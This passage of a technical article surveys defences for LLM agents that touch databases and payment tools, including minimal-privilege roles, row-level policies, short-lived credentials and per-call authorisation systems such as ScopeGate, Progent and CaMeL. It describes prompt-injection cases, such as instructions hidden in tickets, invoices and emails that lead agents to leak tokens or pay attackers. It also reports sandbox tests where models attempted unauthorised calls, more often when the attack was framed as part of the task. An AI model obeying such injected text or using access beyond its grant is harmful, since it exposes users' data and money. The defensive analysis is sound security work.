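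A connector from AWS Labs used a list of forbidden SQL instead. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), published on 4 September, the list was incomplete, and an attacker might have been able to modify data despite the read-only setting. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reported a more serious way around the same read-only check. Such lists are hard to complete because SQL has many ways to make a change, and a new version of the database may add more.

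AWS calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges "the strongest control", since the database then enforces the limit whatever SQL it receives. For read-only use, AWS advises administrators to grant the role only the rights to connect, use the necessary schemas and read from them, and to make its transactions read-only by default. It also warns against logging in as a superuser. Withholding write privileges matters most, because a session can't grant itself rights it lacks, but it can switch off a read-only default, much as the SQL in Datadog's case could end the transaction.

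Other projects have these faults too. Akamai used an automated tool to review about 300 official connectors and found vulnerabilities in the ones for Apache Pinot, Apache Doris and Alibaba RDS, all widely used systems. Akamai sees missing or faulty validation between connector and database as a common theme, although three out of 300 is weak evidence for that unless the tool missed many vulnerable connectors.

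Better connectors list what an agent may do instead of what it may not. Microsoft (2026) describes one that exposes only the tables, views and stored procedures named in its configuration, and limits which fields each role can see. These limits still have to be set carefully. Microsoft's own simplified example gives anonymous users every permission on a table of customers.

Datadog points out that a traditional application would never run arbitrary SQL from a user, but that agents often need to run it to be useful, for instance to answer a question nobody anticipated. This is an argument for leaving connectors open-ended. A restricted database role limits agents' usefulness least, because the agent can still write any query, and the database rejects those that exceed the role's permissions.

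### How read access can leak data

A role without write rights can't falsify an approval, but an attacker may still get the agent to pass on what it reads. The security company General Analysis demonstrated this in 2025 with Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. Willison (2025) summarises the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains an attacker's instructions, and the assistant copies secret access tokens from a private table into a reply on that ticket, where the attacker can read them.

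The assistant connected through a role that bypasses row-level security, so the policies protecting the private table had no effect. The same role let it read text from strangers and write where they could read it. A role limited to support tickets would have prevented the leak, since the assistant would not have had access to the tokens.

Willison notes that Supabase already recommended a read-only mode, which stops an agent from leaking data by writing it back to the database. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) reports no customer leak through the connector and says that row-level security stays fully enforced. That is correct only in a narrow sense, because the connector's role was exempt from the row-level rules. Supabase partly concedes this when it adds that the connector may run with higher privileges.

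Supabase also regards prompt injection as the main concern, even in read-only mode. It wrapped query results in warnings to the model and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. Both reduced the risk but did not remove it. Its main advice now is never to connect an agent to production data. A developer's assistant can follow this advice by working on a test copy, but the expense agent has to read real claims.

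The expense agent can pass on data through at least its chat replies and the reasons it writes for managers. An employee could submit a claim whose description hides an instruction to list colleagues' open claims in the next reply, and some of those claims may be for medical costs. Leaving out the bank accounts limits the damage, but the descriptions are still exposed because the agent needs them to do its job.

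### Acting as the user, and for a short time

The company can limit such leaks by giving the chat less access than the agent that decides on claims. OWASP recommends that an agent working for a user should act in other systems as that user, with the least privilege necessary. If each employee's chat session logs in to the database under the employee's own name, through a group role called `employee_chat`, one policy is enough:

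```sql
CREATE POLICY own_claims ON expenses.claims
  FOR SELECT TO employee_chat
  USING (employee_login = session_user);
```

An instruction in a claim's description can then reveal only the employee's own claims. The employee also can't approve anything, so nobody can misuse the chat to approve a claim. Developers sometimes keep one shared login and have the connector store the employee's name in a session variable that the policy reads. This works only if the agent can't send its own SQL, because it could otherwise change the variable. `session_user` is safer, since ordinary roles can't change it.

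A user's identity can carry more rights than the agent's own role. If a manager with a limit of €5,000 opens the same chat, the agent inherits rights that `expense_agent` never had, and a hidden line in an invoice could make the agent use them. The company should keep approval rights out of chat sessions, whoever opens them. Small claims still need the agent's own role, because the employee has no approval authority for the agent to use.

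Both kinds of login need a credential, which somebody can steal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that this happens when organisations leave agents' keys unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. A short-lived credential limits how long a stolen copy works. Before each run, a separate program can set a new random password and an expiry time:

```sql
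ALTER ROLE expense_agent PASSWORD 'new random value'
  VALID UNTIL '2026-10-07 09:15+00';
```

PostgreSQL checks the expiry time only when a session logs in with the password. A session that is already open continues after the password expires, so the program also has to close the agent's connections at the end of the run. The agent must not be able to read or renew the password.

Short-lived credentials do little to stop an agent from causing damage while they are still valid, because the damage can happen quickly. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. But if Crane's token had expired after the job he created it for, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it.

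## Checking each action against rules outside the model

A database can reject an approval above €200, but agents also use tools outside the database, such as one that sends money through a payment service. A company can put its own software between the model and these tools to check each call against a set of rules, then run or reject it.

### Capability gating and per-call authorisation

Capability gating limits which tools an agent can use. Per-call authorisation is a check, made outside the model, of whether the agent may make a specific tool call with the given arguments.

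Suppose a shop gives its support agent a refund tool, and a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to send the refund to a stranger. The agent then calls a permitted tool with a forbidden payee. Capability gating doesn't stop this, because the agent is supposed to make refunds. Nor does checking the format of the arguments, because the stranger's account number is as well formed as the customer's.

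*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two controls on 609 attacks from AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark. A list of exactly the tools each task needed would have let through 99 of the attacks, because those attacks misused a tool on the list. A list that also fixed the arguments would have let through one. Both lists came from the benchmark's own solutions, which a real company doesn't have.

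### What three products check by default

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public source code of three products to find out whether anything checks the argument values after the model proposes a call and before the tool runs. LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex are frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

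All three products had capability gating, which limits the tools an agent can call, but none checked by default whether the argument values were authorised. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually validates the format of the arguments and runs the tool. LlamaIndex checks that a tool with that name exists, then passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit limits the agent to a list of actions and to the scope of its key, but forwards the amount and the customer as the model wrote them.

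Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap in a simulated shop. He gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it.

This is a gap in the default settings, and he does not call it a vulnerability. Developers can add their own checks or ask a person to confirm calls. He also did not examine Stripe's hosted servers, which may check more than the public code does. Still, a company building on these products should assume it must add the check itself.

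### ScopeGate's checks on one payment

Mellafe Zuvic wrote a program called ScopeGate to fill the gap. It contains no language model and compares each call with a policy that the company has written. Suppose the expense company now lets its agent pay small claims, and the agent proposes to pay a €180 hotel bill:

`send_payment(account="hotel_017", amount=180)`

ScopeGate goes through its checks in a fixed order and refuses the call at the first failure:

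1. **Scope.** The policy has to list `send_payment`. A misspelled tool name, or a tool that the agent has discovered by itself, fails here.
2. **Allowed values.** The account has to be on the company's list of verified payees. If a hidden line in the invoice has led the agent to use an attacker's account, the call fails.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount has to be a finite number between zero and the ceiling, here €200.
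4. **Idempotency.** The call needs an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request. The key has to come from trusted software and not from the model. ScopeGate only checks that there is a key, so the payment service still has to reject a second payment with the same one.
5. **Default denial.** ScopeGate runs the call only if it has passed every check. If ScopeGate itself hits an error, it refuses the call.

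The money check is easy to get wrong. An earlier version rejected amounts above the ceiling but accepted NaN ("not a number"), because the comparison "NaN is greater than 200" evaluates to false. The current version accepts only amounts within the range, so it rejects NaN.

No part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise the text that changed the account in the call could also add that account to the list of verified payees. The expense company would break this rule if it let an agent read invoices and add new hotels to the list. An attacker could then send one invoice to get onto the list and a second to get paid.

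If the company follows the rule, ScopeGate's decision doesn't depend on why the model proposed a bad call. It refuses an unlisted account whether the cause was an injected instruction, a mistake or tampering with the model during training.

### How often models attempt unauthorised calls

Mellafe Zuvic also measured how often 27 models tried to make unauthorised calls in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The injected text presented the forbidden action as a required step in the user's task. The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for the 15 flagship models, but both groups included models with high rates. Individual rates ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 1 for GPT-4o mini.

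The sandbox stopped every call from having a real effect, so these were attempts rather than breaches. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence intervals for the two averages. He sorted the models into groups himself, by price and suitability for large volumes of work, so the groups don't show which models companies use. But if companies choose cheaper models for routine jobs like processing expenses, those jobs may need an outside check the most.

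In separate tests, the wording of the attack made a large difference. GLM-4.7 attempted the forbidden action in 28.3% of trials when the injected text simply demanded it, and in 100% when the text presented it as part of the task. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9%. A company that tests its agent only with crude attacks may therefore greatly overestimate the agent's safety.

The tests of ScopeGate itself were small. None of 48 prepared attacks got through. A language model then attacked it for 40 rounds, learning the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts, and all failed. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test, but ten are too few to show that false denials are rare. A program that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still allow ten in a row about 11% of the time.

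Independent researcher Mellafe Zuvic wrote both ScopeGate and the attacks, and he does not claim that the results prove the tool secure.

### Progent's rules for each task

Someone has to write ScopeGate's rules in advance, which is practical for an agent with one fixed job. For agents with varied tasks, Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the rules when each task begins and update them as the agent works. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

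1. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, but no outside data. It writes a policy that only allows the agent to search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes to let the agent read email and post to Slack. This gives the agent more access, so somebody has to approve it.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes to allow posts to that name only. This reduces the agent's access, so it takes effect automatically.
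4. One of the messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The policy has no rule that allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call. If the hidden text also persuades the model to propose such a rule, that proposal needs approval too.

Progent decides whether an update needs approval with an SMT solver, a program that answers questions of formal logic. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

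A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that every call the new policy allows was already allowed. Injected text therefore can't expand the agent's access unless somebody approves it. When Progent blocks a call, it gives the agent an error message, and the agent can try another way to finish the task.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% with no protection to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. These figures come from the current version of the paper, which Parkinson and colleagues date to May 2026.

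In these main tests, the system simulated a careless user by approving every request for more access. The low rates therefore show that the model wrote good policies, not that the approval step worked. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone lowered the rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of later updates needed approval, and when a person reviewed them carefully, no attack succeeded. That result assumes a reviewer who understands security well and never gives the agent unrestricted use of a sensitive tool.

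### MiniScope and CaMeL

MiniScope calculates an agent's permissions from the scopes that online services already use to limit access tokens. As *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* describes it, MiniScope first works out which scopes contain others. A scope for reading and writing mail, for example, contains the scope for reading it. Where several choices remain, it solves an integer program, a calculation that finds the cheapest combination of yes-or-no decisions. In a simple version, x(s) is 1 if the agent receives scope s and 0 if it does not, c(s) is the cost assigned to that scope, and the program minimises

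Σ c(s) · x(s)

while making sure that the chosen scopes cover everything the task needs.

Somebody still has to set the weights, and two combinations of scopes may be weighted equally. The service can then enforce the chosen combination by refusing any request outside the token's scopes. However, a scope usually limits the type of operation but not its values, so a token that allows refunds would normally allow them to any payee.

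CaMeL protects an agent's plan from the data the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes the plan. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the security policy before every tool call. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python.

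For the expense agent, the plan might be to read the claim, have the quarantined model extract the amount from the invoice, and approve the claim if the amount is €200 or less. A hidden line in the invoice can't add a step to this plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan before the quarantined model read the invoice. But the line might cause the quarantined model to return the wrong amount.

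The privileged model has to know in advance what each tool's results will look like. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this information and that CaMeL needed it to achieve reasonable results. The paper treats adding it as a modest, one-time job.

CaMeL can also block legitimate calls. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and raise a standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. When Sharma and colleagues tested this task, CaMeL blocked the correct update, presumably because the new amount came from a file that an attacker could have changed. Progent allowed the correct amount but would also have allowed 0, 0.01 or 12,000. The same problem arises with every claim the expense agent handles, since the amount always comes from somebody else's document.

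### Offering the agent fewer tools

Some newer systems restrict which tools the model sees, so it can't propose certain calls. This should also help with models that turn to a more privileged tool after an error.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, choose the tools again at every step. Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, needs a description of what each tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. It then looks for the sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal with the lowest score:

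score = number of steps + λ × total risk.

A read-only tool has a risk of 0, a tool that makes a reversible change has a risk of 1, and a tool that makes an irreversible change, sends something out or moves money has a risk of 4. The company sets λ, the weight given to risk. A single irreversible step scores 1 + 4λ and three read-only steps score 3, so the method chooses the longer route if λ is greater than 0.5.

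The agent sees only the tools for the next step, and a risky tool stays hidden until a trusted step has established that its use is authorised. For example, the email-sending tool appears only after the recipient has been confirmed from a source other than the email's text.

Iyer and Babu tested the method with 100 tools and a simulated agent that obeyed every injected instruction it could. Every attack succeeded when all the tools were visible, but none did under causal gating with λ = 2, and the agent still completed all 182 ordinary tasks. With λ = 0.5, it failed half of the tasks that required an authorised high-risk action.

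Seven real models also made no forbidden calls under causal gating, compared with a rate of 25% under an older method that ignored risk. Causal gating used about 17% more tokens, the units of text that models process. However, Iyer and Babu wrote the benchmark themselves, and the 25% rate follows from its design, because a quarter of the attack tasks contained a risky shortcut.

The protection also depends on attackers being unable to forge confirmations. When injected text could forge one, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time. Causal gating doesn't check arguments either, so once the expense agent has access to `send_payment`, it can send money to any account.

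Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, choose the tools once, before a session starts. They find out which tools a task needs by removing them in a sandbox and running the task again. A tool's necessity is

P(success with the tool) − P(success without the tool).

One of their examples is an assistant with 47 tools that finds failed software releases and files bug reports. It used a command-line tool in 31% of its runs, so a count of past use would have suggested it needed this tool. But removing the tool made no measurable difference, because the assistant could read the same logs elsewhere. Removing the tool for creating bug reports lowered the success rate from 93% to 8%.

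PRISM groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role a set of tools. Across three benchmarks, roles had an average of 9.9 tools instead of 45.7. The agents completed 78.2% of tasks, compared with 79.4% with full access, a difference that could be due to chance. Injected instructions led to at least one high-risk action in 6.1% of attack cases, down from 58.2%. Most of the remaining failures occurred where the task required write access.

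### How much work the checks cost

The makers of a security system usually report how many attacks it stops and how many tasks the agent still completes. An attack can also fail because the model ignores it, in which case the test doesn't show whether the security system would have stopped the call. Sharma and colleagues therefore put calls to the systems directly. They generated 10,471 test calls from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, most of them unnecessary for the task, and recorded which ones each system would allow. They define leakage as

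leakage = weight of the unnecessary calls allowed / weight of all unnecessary calls.

A harmless read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that affects money or another person has a weight of 27.

The tests covered Progent, CaMeL and three other systems. Permission Assistant uses a model to judge each call against the user's request. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, also uses a model to judge each call. AC4A has a model write one policy for the whole task. The table gives percentages for tests in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies or judged the calls. "Optional calls" are legitimate calls that the task doesn't strictly need at that point.

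| System | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Optional calls refused | Tasks completed without → with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1 | 96.1 | 8.8 | 85.6 → 74.2 |
| CaMeL | 9.0 | 70.0 | 41.5 | 86.6 → 64.9 |
| Progent | 10.3 | 90.2 | 22.7 | 87.6 → 87.6 |
| AC4A | 11.1 | 71.5 | 30.9 | 85.6 → 50.5 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1 | not measured | 1.3–2.5 (smaller set) | 92.4 → 89.0 |

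Progent and AC4A had almost the same leakage, but agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent. A stricter system therefore doesn't have to reduce the number of tasks agents complete, and blocking many useful calls doesn't necessarily make a system safer. The differences in leakage among the first four systems are too small to rank them. The study's lead researcher helped to create AC4A, so AC4A's poor result makes the study more credible.

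The drop in completed tasks also depends on the model. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 5 but by only 4.1 points with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which completed fewer tasks even without CaMeL. Progent caused no drop with Sonnet 5 and a 5.2-point drop with Haiku 4.5.

PRISM's evaluation gave a different result for Progent and CaMeL, with agents completing slightly more tasks with CaMeL (77.1%) than with Progent (76.3%). Progent also let at least one high-risk action through in 20.5% of attack cases, far more than the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues report. Luo and colleagues used older models and measured attacks differently. They also wrote Progent's policies by hand for each type of task, which they say caused failures on unanticipated tasks. Because they built a competing system, they may not have set up Progent as well as its developers would.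 Companies should test a system on their own tasks before relying on any of these figures.

The systems also differ in who has to do the work.

| System | Who or what writes the policy | What the system restricts | Extra computing | Burden on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | The company | Tools, argument values, amounts | A few comparisons per call | Writing the rules and updating the lists |
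| Progent | A model, from the user's request | Tools and argument values | Up to two model calls after each tool call | Approving requests for more access |
| MiniScope | A calculation from published scopes | Types of operation | A calculation to choose the scopes | Setting the costs |
| CaMeL | The company writes the policy; a model writes the plan | Where the data in each call came from | A second model and an interpreter | Describing every tool's results |
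| Causal gating | The company describes each tool | Tools visible at each step | A search before each step | Rating every tool's risk |
| PRISM | Experiments in a sandbox | Tools available in a session | 512 test runs per benchmark | Reviewing roles; confirming access in 6.8% of sessions |

The delays these systems add to an agent are harder to compare, because neither Mellafe Zuvic nor Shi and colleagues report a delay per call, and PRISM's times cover whole runs. ScopeGate's comparisons should take very little time, while a user waiting for an answer may notice the delay from Progent's additional model calls.

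### False claims that satisfy every rule

Suppose an employee forges a €180 hotel receipt and asks to be reimbursed into their own account, which is on the list of verified payees. The tool, the account and the amount are all permitted, and the payment has a new idempotency key. ScopeGate lets the forgery through, as does the database procedure, and so would any system that checks only these values. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the access the task requires.

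The company can make such fraud harder by requiring each receipt to match the hotel's booking record. But this check only compares two records, so it fails if the employee can falsify both.

Some false payments get through because the rules are too simple. ScopeGate checks the account and the amount separately, so it would allow a payment of the right amount to the wrong hotel if both hotels were on the list. The company can avoid this by having its software take the account from the claim, as the database procedure does, instead of accepting it from the model.

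ScopeGate's ceiling also applies to one payment at a time, so the company still needs a separate limit on the total. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

### Policies that repeat the model's mistakes

A model-written policy can contain the same kind of error it is supposed to stop. Mellafe Zuvic considers this approach circular because an injected instruction that corrupts a tool call could also corrupt the rules for that call. Progent reduces this risk by writing the first policy before the model reads any outside data. The solver then detects every attempt to expand that policy.

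The solver compares each new policy with the old one, so it can't detect whether the first policy was too broad. In the rent example, Progent let the agent set the payment to a wrong amount even though nobody had attacked the agent.

Progent also assumes that the user is honest, which is reasonable for a personal assistant. But at the expense company, the user is often the person asking for money. If an employee writes "pay my €900 claim, my manager has agreed", the model may write a policy that allows exactly this payment. The expense company therefore needs rules that don't depend on the employee's request. Progent supports such rules and gives them priority over the ones the model writes.

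A model may also write different policies for the same request, although Progent applies a finished policy the same way every time. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their test of Progent with identical inputs, its decisions changed for about 7.5% of the calls. When Haiku 4.5 wrote the policies, leakage rose from 10.3% to 13.1%, and the share of required calls that Progent allowed fell from 90.2% to 85.9%.

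People also make mistakes when writing policies, as the handwritten ones in PRISM's evaluation show. But a colleague can review the expense agent's single policy before the company uses it. A general assistant gets a new policy with each request, so the company could let a model write the detailed rules while the company itself sets fixed limits on payments, deletions and permission changes.
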